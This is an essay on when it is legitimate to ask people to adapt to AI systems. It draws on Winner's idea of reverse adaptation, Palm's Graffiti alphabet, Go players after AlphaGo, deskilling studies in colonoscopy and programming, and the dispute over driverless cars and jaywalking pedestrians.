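# When It Is Legitimate to Ask People to Adapt to AI, Rather Than the Reverse

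## What does it mean to ask people to adapt to AI?

Adaptation to artificial intelligence (AI) is any change that people make or undergo so that they and an AI system fit together. Most research on that fit tries instead to get AI systems to do what people want, which the field calls alignment. But people change too, usually in small ways. For example, a customer types a long, polite account of a missing parcel into a shop's chatbot and gets back a paragraph about opening hours. The customer tries again with the words "missing parcel" and gets a useful answer. Next time, the customer starts with those two words.

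So far the customer has gained a skill, which is knowing how to get results from the system. If the customer also starts keeping order numbers at hand and never asks two questions in one message, their conduct has changed too. The shop may meanwhile rewrite its returns form so that the software can read it, which changes the surroundings for everyone who deals with the shop, including people who never use the chatbot. Once enough customers write in clipped phrases, shared norms may shift, so that a long message seems inconsiderate and asking to speak to a person seems like asking for a favour. Finally, the customer may come to care less about being heard out and more about speed, with friends as well as with shops, which would be a change of values.

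A value, in this sense, is a lasting view of what matters, which a person uses to judge their own preferences. Someone who comes to think patience is a waste of time has a new value. A preference only ranks one option above another and may not last, like wanting to type rather than phone this week. A change in values is harder to assess than a new skill. Skills mostly add to what a person can do, so a customer who learns to write short messages to an AI can still write a long letter. But someone whose values have changed now judges the change by the new values.

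The shop can also ask for these changes in different ways. When it recommends short messages in a line above the text box, it is giving advice, and a customer who ignores it loses a few minutes. If the shop closes its phone line, using the chatbot becomes a condition of access, and a customer who refuses goes without the refund. A manager who tells the shop's staff to put every query through the same chatbot is giving a command, and staff who disobey face a penalty. Commands usually leave the least room to refuse, but a condition attached to something people cannot do without, such as a welfare payment, can leave less room than many commands.

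Much adaptation also happens without anyone asking for it. Nobody told the public to find long messages inconsiderate, for example. Someone who receives a request can at least find out who is making it and by what right, but when habits drift, there is no one to ask. An earlier generation of writers on technology worried about this drift.

### Ends that follow the means

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) called one form of adapting to technology reverse adaptation, or "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means." In the ordinary picture of tool use, a person has an end in mind, picks a tool and judges the result by that end. Winner argued that this is the exception in large technical systems. Most people enter such a system at a single point, as a worker or a consumer, and have no say in its purpose. The purpose can then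 change to suit the equipment.

Winner distinguished reverse adaptation from the familiar complaint that workers must fit themselves to an organisation's order and pace. A clerk who keeps up with a machine at work has changed their conduct. Reverse adaptation begins when the clerk goes home and judges dinner and conversation by output per minute. Winner accepted efficiency norms on the assembly line but objected that such norms "have escaped their accustomed sphere." One of the book's examples is the popularity of speed-reading courses. Reading can serve many purposes, and slow reading leaves time to think, but the courses reduced it to words per minute and comprehension.

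The machine-scored tests of the College Entrance Examination Board are a clearer example of this mechanism. American pupils took them when applying to university, and the tests could record only what a pupil could mark in pencilled squares in four hours. Pupils spent much of their last school year practising for this format. An official of the testing organisation, whom Winner quotes, said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the Board did not test it. The aims of schooling narrowed to fit a test that left out writing, although no one had decided that writing mattered less.

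This evidence is thin. Winner had the official's remark and a general worry about falling standards, but no measurement of how far writing had declined, and he concedes that people might, with "heroic efforts", keep the standards of their work out of the rest of their lives. The idea itself also has a problem. Winner counts the need to communicate turning into a need for telephone service as a case of ends bending to means. That fits the definition, yet few people would say that the telephone weakened their values. Perhaps the difference is whether the older purpose survives within the newer one. A person with a telephone still wants to talk to a sister in another town, while a pupil drilled for the squares may no longer want to write anything.

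Reverse adaptation is sometimes the work of a particular organisation. Winner observed that after the moon landings, NASA needed new reasons to exist, and its proposals ranged from a space shuttle to colonies on asteroids. The argument for each was that the team and its equipment should not be broken up. In such a case, the organisation asks the public to want what it happens to be able to supply.

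### "Man conforms"

The organisers of the 1933 world's fair in Chicago put the thought more bluntly in their motto: "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms." University of Illinois Press gives this wording on its page for Cheryl Ganz's history *The 1933 Chicago World's Fair*, and the encyclopedia article *World's Fairs 1933-1939* traces the slogan to the fair's official guidebook. *A Century of Progress Records*, Chicago Public Library's guide to the fair's archive, has a milder version, "Man Adapts". Not everyone at the fair conformed. The publisher names the fan dancer Sally Rand, African Americans and groups of working women among the people who pressed their own ideas of progress on the fair.

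Even the official literature was inconsistent. In *A Century of Progress Exposition*, the fair's book of views, Allen Albert (1933) told readers that "humanity now writes its own prescription" and presented the new uses of science as an offer, ending with the question "Do you want them?" An offer is much gentler than a motto about conforming because people can refuse it. But Albert also expected electricity to spread cities over unprecedented areas, and a visitor who answered no would still have had to live in the city that resulted from everyone else accepting.

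The cognitive scientist Donald Norman later turned the motto around. Norman's version, "People Propose, Science Studies, Technology Conforms," is the epigraph of his book *Things That Make Us Smart* and also appears on his personal page, *Don Norman*. Decades after the fair, in *People-Centered (Not Tech-Driven) Design*, Norman (2018) was still asking how technology had come to matter more than people and how to reverse that.

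Norman's version, that machines should fit people, is the sensible default. A chatbot's designers can change it without any loss to the chatbot, but every adjustment a customer makes takes time or displaces a habit worth keeping. One repair to the software also spares every later customer the same trouble.

The default cannot be absolute, because every tool requires its users to learn something. People have to learn how to hold a pencil and ride a bicycle. Even if a chatbot could handle every possible phrasing, its users would still have to learn where it tends to go wrong. Norman's own rules for designers allow for this. They include using "knowledge in the head" as well as knowledge in the world, and standardising when all else fails, according to CSUN's *Don Norman*, a page of readings at California State University, Northridge. People have to learn the knowledge in their heads and the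 standards. The default is therefore a presumption, and anyone who wants people to change when the machine could change instead owes them a reason.

### Alignment in both directions

Some researchers now treat adjustment on both sides as a goal. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) built a framework from 411 publications, nearly all from between January 2019 and January 2024, which they selected from 34,213. The framework has two halves, "aligning AI to humans" and "aligning humans to AI". The first is what most people in the field mean by alignment, in which researchers work out what people value and build that into the training and testing of AI systems.

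Shen and colleagues describe two kinds of human adaptation to AI. The first is learning to perceive, explain and criticise AI, which includes basic education about AI, explanations of a system's outputs, adjusting one's trust to a system's track record, and auditing systems already in use. The second concerns behaviour, such as writing better prompts, handing over tasks and learning from AI tutors. It also covers the wider effects on jobs, creativity and relationships, and society's response through regulation. They say the purpose is to support people in understanding, critiquing, collaborating with and adapting to AI. Under "safeguarding co-adaptation", they also want people to have the training and monitoring tools to notice when a system is pursuing a risky course and to step in. Much of this adaptation would give people more control than they had before, as when a customer learns when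 to distrust a chatbot.

Still, the heading "aligning humans to AI" covers too much to settle whether a given change is acceptable. It includes learning to phrase a request, passing a law to restrain the system, and things that happen to people, such as losing a job. Most of the discussion concerns skill and conduct. Values are largely left as an open question, since Shen and colleagues call AI's impact on them uncertain and recommend continuous study. A deeper problem is that they choose human values as the target to which AI should align, while also observing that using AI alters people's values. If they are right on both counts, the target moves, and a system might come to match its users' values partly by having shaped them. Shen and colleagues ask how people can most appropriately respond to AI's influence, but they offer no test of when human adaptation is permissible, though that is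 perhaps more than one should expect of a literature review. Without such a test, the framework cannot by itself justify asking anyone to change.

*Co-Alignment* (2025), a later paper of the same kind, has a similar gap. It let an AI system and simulated stand-ins for people adjust to each other, with a cap on how far behaviour could drift, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a number for how far one probability distribution departs from another). Robustness in unfamiliar conditions rose by 23%, and the signalling conventions the two sides developed beat handcrafted ones by 84%. These are striking figures, but the stand-ins had no values to lose. Capping the amount of change is also a poor way to control what kind of change occurs. Learning sign language changes a person's behaviour a great deal and harms no one, whereas someone who stopped minding being lied to might behave almost as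 before. The researchers say that their technical bounds leave open how much influence AI should have on human thinking.

The idea has still attracted interest. A 2025 workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received more than 100 submissions, and a session that year at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, drew over 100 people. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-hour workshop for CHI in Barcelona in April 2026 on four themes: the values that should guide alignment, the interfaces for it, ways of evaluating it, and how people and AI evolve together over time. One of its questions, how to "uplift and retain human agency", comes close to the question of permission, but the proposal treats it as a problem for designers. In education, *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments*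 (2025) likewise calls for people to have the literacy and agency to guide and challenge AI systems. Whether a pupil or teacher may decline to co-adapt is a separate question that good interfaces will not settle.

### Autonomy and legitimacy

To explain what it means to ask people to adapt to AI, we need to say what they could lose. The usual answer is autonomy, the ability to form one's own aims, reflect on them and act on them. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, describe it as self-rule, which includes the capacities themselves, the duties these place on others, respect from other people, self-respect, and exercising the capacities. It also requires outside resources, such as money, law and information. An AI system can therefore reduce someone's autonomy without affecting their thinking, by changing the resources available to them. Some limits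 matter little, though. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, Laitinen and Sahlgren contrast obstructing a person's religion, which is a grave matter, with making them stop at a red light, which hardly violates their autonomy. Having to type "missing parcel" is a minor limit of the second kind.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an aim a person's own. On the procedural view, an aim is autonomous, whatever its content, if it arose without deception or manipulation and the person would stand by it on reflection. Even a monk's vow of obedience can be autonomous in this sense. The substantive view is stricter. It holds that some aims, such as a settled wish to be servile, are not autonomous even if the person calmly endorses them, and that a choice made where no decent alternative exists may not be autonomous either. Consider the customer who now values speed over being heard. A proceduralist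 would ask whether the customer noticed this change and would keep it. A defender of the substantive view would also ask whether the customer still has the option of phoning a person.

Both views have drawbacks. Under the procedural view, it may be acceptable for people to settle for a bad arrangement because nothing better was available, as long as they reflected carefully. The substantive view requires someone to decide which aims and options are good enough, and that person may end up overruling people about their own lives.

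A request or change is legitimate when it is acceptable because of how it came about and who had the standing to ask for it, not only because of its results. Suppose the shop secretly slowed the chatbot's replies to long messages until everyone wrote short ones, and everyone saved time. Customers would still have a complaint, because the shop never asked them. A legitimate change can also turn out badly. A town that holds an open vote to move its parking permits online might end up with a clumsy system. Standing also has limits. A shop may set terms for its own refunds, within the law, but it has no say over how its customers talk to their friends.

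It is reasonable to ask people to adapt to AI when doing so does not wrong them. Adaptation becomes erosion when it weakens people's values, or their ability to form and act on them, in a way they could fairly object to. Knowing whether a change affects someone's skills, conduct or values is not enough to tell whether it is erosion. Someone who starts using a translation system for work and ends up devoted to Portuguese poetry has new values but no grounds for objection. A doctor who set out only to learn the skill of working with an AI system's suggestions could fairly object if she ended up unable to reach a judgement without them.

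## When is adapting to AI like learning any other tool?

People learn to type, drive and read maps, and it is not wrong to expect this of them. The best case for asking people to adapt to AI is that most of the adaptation is similar, in that it takes modest effort and gives them an ability worth having. The pocket computers of the 1990s are a good test of this idea because two companies took opposite approaches to the same problem.

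### An alphabet for the machine

Apple's Newton, released in 1993, let people write on its screen in their ordinary handwriting and tried to convert it into typed text. It did this so badly that the comic strip *Doonesbury* made fun of it, showing a man who writes "Does this work?" and a Newton that displays "Egg freckles?" According to O'Reilly's *Typing Without a Keyboard*, a chapter from a PalmPilot guide, there were too many handwriting styles for one small computer to handle. The Computer History Museum says investors lost about a billion dollars on the first generation of pen computers.

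Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, had also spent years trying to make computers read the way people write. He then took the opposite approach with Graffiti, a simplified alphabet that people would learn so that computers could read their writing. Every letter except X is a single fixed stroke, and an upward stroke gives a capital. Pen-Based Computing's *Graffiti Marks the Writing on the Wall* (1994) said the design "shifts a bit of the burden from the computer to the user". The same article reports that, in Palm's own internal tests, people became usefully competent in about 20 minutes, could reach 30 words a minute, and remembered 97% of the letters after a week away. In Pen Computing's *Jeff Hawkins*, Hawkins argued that people already spend weeks or months learning to type, so 15 minutes with a pen is not much to ask.

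Some users complained that technology was supposed to serve them. But Palm's Pilot, which went on sale in 1996 with Graffiti built in, sold very well, and the company's handhelds later took 70% of the market. Hawkins doesn't credit this success to training the user instead of the machine, calling handwriting recognition "kind of a red herring" in the same profile and saying the Newton would have failed anyway. The Pilot also cost under $300, fitted in a shirt pocket and shared its data with a desktop computer. Its sales are therefore weak evidence of whether it was fair to ask people to learn Graffiti.

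Learning Graffiti did not change the user's aim. The new strokes were only a way to do something the user already wanted to do, such as jotting down a phone number. The user also benefited from the effort, as Palm did. Users could take notes quickly and accurately, and could even write without looking at the screen, because each letter could go on top of the last.

People could also see what Graffiti demanded of them. It came with a tutorial, and anyone could look over the whole alphabet and decide whether to learn it. The choice was reversible too. Palm sold Graffiti separately for $79 as an add-on for several devices, including the Newton, so an owner who disliked it could go back to the old method or to paper. Nobody could yet build a pocket computer that read everyone's handwriting, and until somebody could, Palm had the kind of reason needed to ask people to change instead of the machine.

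These are four possible conditions for reasonable adaptation: the aim stays the same, the person making the effort benefits, the demand is visible, and the person can go back to the old way. The customer who learned to type "missing parcel" into a shop's chatbot meets most of them, though the customer had to guess what the shop wanted. Graffiti also made mistakes easy to notice. When a user drew a letter badly, the wrong letter appeared on the screen at once, and spotting it took no expertise. With many AI systems, mistakes are not this easy to notice, and most of the problems with comparing AI to other tools come from this difference.

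### When both sides adjust

If it helps when users learn a little, it might help more when the machine learns too. The 2025 *Co-Alignment* experiment tested this on a navigation task. An AI system had to cross an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles but could see only the three-by-three patch around it. Its simulated human partner saw the whole map and could send short hints, such as a compass direction or a number. When both could adapt, the pair reached the goal in 85.5% of runs, compared with 70.3% when only the AI system adapted, and took about six fewer steps on average.

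The designers gave the simulated partner some human-like flaws by having it garble 5% of its signals and adopt new conventions slowly. But it never got tired or annoyed, and it had no other demands on its time. The comparison was uneven, because the version in which only the AI adapted also lacked an instructor module and two other components. The result is decent evidence that two programs coordinate better when both can adapt, but it is very weak evidence about people, who might benefit less from adapting or mind it more.

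### What Go players learned

The best historical record of people adapting to AI comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within about a year players could study with superhuman programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used one such program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed comparatively little over the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply.

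Players also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues identified the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game on record, and after 2016 this move came sooner than expected from the long-term trend. Novel moves had been clearly worse on average than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but most of that gap disappeared afterwards.

The improvement would be less impressive if players had only memorised the program's moves, so the researchers checked for that. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from the one the program preferred, and those moves got better too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that stage 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game, so players had no memorised sequence to follow. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred moves. Memorisation may still explain some of the improvement, especially in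 the opening, but it can't explain all of it.

A before-and-after comparison leaves room for other causes. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps address this. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new software, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

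The effect on Go as a whole may have been smaller than this suggests. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied over 118,000 games played since 1600 and found that AI caused only a modest and short-lived disruption in how players open. This is compatible with the result from Shin and colleagues, because they looked at the first 60 moves and Beheim looked at only the first two. Players seem to have kept most of their opening habits and learned to play better in the moves that follow.

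Go satisfies the four conditions about as well as any activity could. The rules fix what counts as winning, so a player's aim can't change much. This also allows researchers to treat closeness to the machine as a measure of success. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) scored players by the gap between their moves and those of a superhuman program, and winners had a smaller average gap (3.43) than losers (3.88). Few other activities would allow this measure, since a novelist, for example, wouldn't necessarily improve by writing more like a chatbot.

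Another reason adaptation went well in Go is that professionals study with the program but play without it, so they had a strong incentive to understand its moves. That incentive is weaker in most workplaces, where people can keep using the AI as they work.

### Finding polyps without the software

The best-known warning comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen, and in 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors detect adenomas without this software once its use becomes routine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland performed 795 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures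 and 22.4% of the later ones.

Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the size of the drop surprised the researchers, according to their comments in The Hospitalist. An earlier eye-tracking study offers a possible explanation. In that study, endoscopists moved their eyes over less of the image when the software was running, perhaps because they were waiting for it to point something out.

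The evidence is limited, though, because the study was not randomised, its periods were short, and changes in the patient mix or the season could explain some of the fall. Budzyń and colleagues call the work hypothesis-generating.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It measured the rate of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was no better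 or worse than their starting rate. Six of the 13 doctors ended lower than they started, five ended higher and two stayed about the same.

Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. Pedersen and colleagues think the timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were using AI in some procedures during the months when researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Perhaps the loss is real but fades after doctors stop using the software. It may also matter that the software never helped the experienced Norwegians, who might not have relied on it enough to lose anything. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

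If the loss does fade, that helps meet the condition that people can undo an adaptation. It helps less in ordinary practice, because hospitals that like the software will keep using it, and doctors will need their unaided skill when the software breaks down or overlooks something. The Polish study measured something much closer to this situation.

### Learning to code with an assistant

Unlike the endoscopists, who already had their skill, people who are still learning may never acquire one, and there is experimental evidence on this. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers through a crowd-work platform and gave them two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI chat assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without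 AI. The study was done through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic.

The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and the researchers think this is how they learned.

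How people used the assistant seemed to matter a good deal. Four developers who handed over all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and took two and a half minutes longer. Two who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so stronger learners may simply have picked better methods. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would know a month later.

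Several later studies have similar results, though none is an exact replication. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code directly or with a chatbot that supplied only short generic snippets. Students with the agent got more of the game working but understood their code much less. Novices with the agent wrote code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. When all the students later had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, which the researchers attribute to their better starting code. The students could tell that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it because it was quick and easy.

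In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, though they may have asked because they were already struggling. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much larger sample, 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces. Practice that showed signs of AI use was associated with slower skill growth, except among users linked to the rosters of two elite contests. The researchers explain this by arguing that qualifying for such contests filters out people who let AI replace their practice. Those who remain, like professional Go players, have to perform without AI.

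A well-designed trial found that students learned more, on average, when they were allowed to use AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and allowed a random half to use AI. On a test without AI, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that smaller lead could be due to chance. The average effect on learning was also positive across 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes collected.

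The conflict is smaller than it looks. Most of the undergraduates who used AI asked it to explain things, and only 9% used it solely to do the work for them. That 9% handed in much better essays than the students without AI, but their advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote alone. The students also all had the same limited time, so they could spend any time they saved on writing on reading instead. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, by contrast, were told to finish as fast as they could, which is closer to the conditions of a job. Whether an employer may require AI at all is a separate question, but an employer that requires it and also rewards speed encourages the kind of use that teaches least.

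None of this proves that AI is weakening skills across society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody knows whether it is. Experiments can measure whether people are learning, but only in small groups. Companies that track AI use on a scale of millions can see the work people produce with it, but not what they could do without it.

### Which skills can people let go?

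If some skills do fade, the natural reply is that people have always let obsolete skills go and were right to. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, call this skill reallocation and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilot. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can focus on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about any findings. If every lost skill counted as erosion, nobody could reasonably ask anyone to learn a tool.

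The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, one of the letter's signatories, has worked out when this reply holds. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss domain-specific autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own actions within a particular field of skill or expertise. Someone can lose it in one field and keep it in others. They accept that a programmer who can no longer code alone may have lost nothing important, as long as the programmer and the AI assistant together do better than the programmer used to. They consider losing the ability to make one's own decisions, or control over one's own values, much more serious than losing mental arithmetic.

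Buijsman and colleagues base their argument on how people notice that a tool has failed. A broken shovel looks and feels broken. A radiologist running an MRI scanner can see that a patient isn't holding their breath and will pause the scan. AI systems usually give no such sign, and a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one and even carry a high confidence score. Users have to question the answer themselves, and they need to know the field to notice that something is off. Buijsman and colleagues also cite evidence that people who rely on decision aids come to trust their own judgement less, so users may hesitate to overrule the system even when they notice a problem.

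The comparison with a calculator is weaker when people need the skill an AI replaces to catch its mistakes. A calculator is almost never wrong, and a shopkeeper who can't multiply 17 by 23 will still notice if three loaves of bread come to four hundred pounds. But if an AI misses a polyp during a colonoscopy, nothing on the screen marks the mistake, so the doctor has to be able to spot the polyp unaided. It seems safe to let a skill go only if something else would reveal the machine's mistakes in time. The case is different if a system judges so much better than people that their corrections mostly add errors, but that is an argument for deferring to the system and needs its own defence.

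Other skills matter because people use them to form their own views. Buijsman and colleagues describe a study in which students reviewed one another's work with prompts from an AI. Their comments were specific and relevant while they had the prompts, but became shorter and more generic once the prompts were removed. To give feedback, a student has to decide what makes a piece of work good. A student who can't do this has nothing to compare the AI's suggestions with and no way to disagree, which would be a problem even if the AI were flawless.

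Programming shows how hard it can be to tell which skills are worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exact syntax will matter less, while debugging, reading code and understanding the concepts behind it will remain necessary for supervising what AI writes. But the developers in their experiment apparently learned to debug by writing code and getting it wrong. If so, people learn to check code by doing the work that the assistant takes over, and they won't keep that skill unless someone sets aside time for it.

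Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospital managers track performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the system switched off. This may well be enough for experienced doctors, particularly if the Norwegian trial's finding of no lasting loss of skill holds up. Trainees have no earlier competence to return to, so they need this practice early. But the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with the software than without it, so patients examined while it is off may be worse served. Their letter includes simulation as well as routine work as options for practice, and simulation looks like the better place for trainees to start, because a missed polyp there harms no one.

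## Who should carry the burden when a machine cannot cope with people as they are?

People who learned Palm's Graffiti alphabet had chosen to buy a pocket computer, but someone crossing a road in front of a driverless car has made no such choice and may not know that the car has no driver. If the car badly handles the way people cross roads, either its makers have to improve it or people have to cross differently. In 2018 several well-known AI researchers argued in public about which should happen.

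### Asking pedestrians to change

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher with a stake in the driverless-car company Drive.AI through a venture fund, thought pedestrians should do some of the adapting. "What we tell people is, 'Please be lawful and please be considerate,'" he said in a Bloomberg story. In practice this meant not jaywalking. Software recognises pedestrians more reliably at crosswalks, where painted lines and traffic lights help it, so driverless cars could be on the streets sooner if people crossed only there.

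Ng pointed out that people have always adjusted to new vehicles. They learned not to stand on railway tracks, and drivers learned to take care around school buses because a child might run out. Drive.AI also took on some of the burden. According to D Magazine, its Texas pilot used bright orange cars with message screens and kept a driver in the front seat as a precaution. *The dance between pedestrians and robocars*, a blog post on the dispute, describes how pedestrians and human drivers already misread each other. A pedestrian steps forward to cross behind a passing car, the driver brakes and waves them across in front, and both lose time. Pedestrians would probably have to learn something about any new kind of driver.

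The roboticist Rodney Brooks found the request so odd that his post *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* attributes it to a "Professor Confused" instead of Ng. The companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and end traffic deaths. Brooks argued that if governments could make everyone behave lawfully just by asking, they could ask people to stop driving drunk and save many lives now, without driverless cars. He also noted that the pedestrians weren't the companies' customers and would be taking a risk so that someone else could ride. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, accused Ng of moving the goalposts and said we already have trains if we want vehicles that are safe only when kept apart from people.

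Brooks's argument shows that asking people to adapt is unreliable, not that it is wrong. Public campaigns sometimes work. Maya Pindeus, whose start-up models pedestrian behaviour, compared Ng's idea to the campaigns against jaywalking that Germany and Austria ran in the 1960s. Pedestrian deaths in Germany fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016, although cars, roads and emergency medicine also improved.

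A bigger problem for Ng's request is that his own comparisons don't support it. A train stays on its track, so people know where not to stand, but a driverless car can turn up on any street. The school bus is an even worse fit. Drivers slow down near one because children can't be relied on to behave, so the people in charge of dangerous machines adjust to the people who might get hurt, whereas Ng wanted the people who might get hurt to adjust. Uber and Waymo, a sister company of Google, didn't take up the argument. Both told the reporter they wanted to build cars that could handle the world as it is.

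### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The dispute was heated partly because a driverless test car had killed someone that March. At about ten at night, an Uber car going 39 miles per hour hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software labelled her a vehicle, then kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she was walking into the car's path. It also could not predict from the start that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk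 might be trying to cross. In documents that Fortune (2019) quoted before the final report, NTSB investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the crash with the braking it was allowed to use. Uber had programmed the car to wait a second before braking in case of a false alarm, and had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone.

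The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety practices, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing as contributing factors. Her crossing broke Arizona law, and the investigators thought methamphetamine may have impaired her judgement.

Ng's request therefore addressed a real danger, and Herzberg might well have lived if she had walked to the crosswalk. But asking people to obey the law only works if they notice the request and are in a fit state to follow it. The median already had four signs telling pedestrians not to cross, but it also had a decorative brick path that looked like a place to walk.

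Most of the changes that followed the crash were to the road and the car, rather than attempts to retrain pedestrians. The city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on and added four more signs. Uber changed its software to allow for jaywalking and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. Testing resumed nine months after the crash. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before Herzberg died, and its operators had sometimes met people crossing mid-block. Uber had known about such people and hadn't yet made these changes, so it is hard to argue that the machine could not be made to cope with them.

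### Beacons for cyclists

In the same month as the crash, Manuel Marsilio, general manager of the Confederation of the European Bicycle Industry, proposed that cyclists make themselves easier for cars to detect. He told carmakers in Geneva that "bicycles will definitely have to communicate with other vehicles," the trade magazine BikeBiz reported. Nearby cars would locate a cyclist by a beacon on the bicycle or a signal from the rider's phone. His reason was that cyclists are hard for human drivers to see and even harder for automated systems to detect. The Register's *Slap visibility beacons on bikes so they can chat to auto autos* adds that the head of Britain's Bicycle Association supported the idea.

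Someone in the audience asked about children without phones. Marsilio replied that it was a matter of safety and that people would have to find solutions for everyone, even if that meant everybody carrying a smartphone or smartwatch. The confederation later said it didn't want beacons to be compulsory.

A voluntary beacon might be a good purchase for a cyclist who rides on dark country roads. But Streetsblog USA expects that once many people have one, those without it would get the blame for being hit, including old people, poor people and anyone who had lost their phone. It quotes the European Cyclists' Federation, which asked whether people want to live in cities where they must remember "keys, wallet, phone" and a device to stop cars running into them. The federation also asked why anyone would over-engineer a problem with known solutions, such as lower speeds and separate cycle paths.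 Streetsblog accepts instrumented bicycles for testing but argues that driverless cars on public streets should have to manage with their own sensors.

Carrying a beacon will become compulsory for cyclists in practice, even if it is voluntary in law, if a court or an insurer starts to treat a missing one as carelessness. Something similar has already happened to pedestrians.

### How "jaywalker" became a word for a careless pedestrian

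Most Americans in 1910 thought of a city street as a public space, open to anyone who didn't endanger or obstruct other people. Children played in it and adults crossed it wherever they liked. The historian Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) describes how this changed over the next two decades. Cars made streets deadly. Traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

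The law initially put the burden on drivers. In 1913 New York's highest court called it common knowledge that the size and weight of cars made them dangerous, and a New York traffic judge said in 1923 that nobody had an inherent right to drive one. Pedestrians, however, had a long-established right to the road, according to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people signed petitions in 1923 for devices that would cut a car's engine at 25 miles per hour, which would have adapted the machine to people. Car dealers and motoring groups paid for a large campaign against the plan, and voters rejected it by a wide margin.

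The motor industry concluded that it had to change what people thought streets were for. Laws against crossing mid-block had mostly failed because pedestrians ignored them and judges took the pedestrians' side. Ridicule worked better: a "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. In Syracuse, a man dressed as Santa Claus shouted the word at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. San Francisco's safety campaigners pulled people into mock courtrooms in the street, and in Grand Rapids, Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining that cutting corners had been fine in the days of horses, but "conditions have changed!" By 1930 most people agreed, readily or grudgingly, that streets were mainly for cars.

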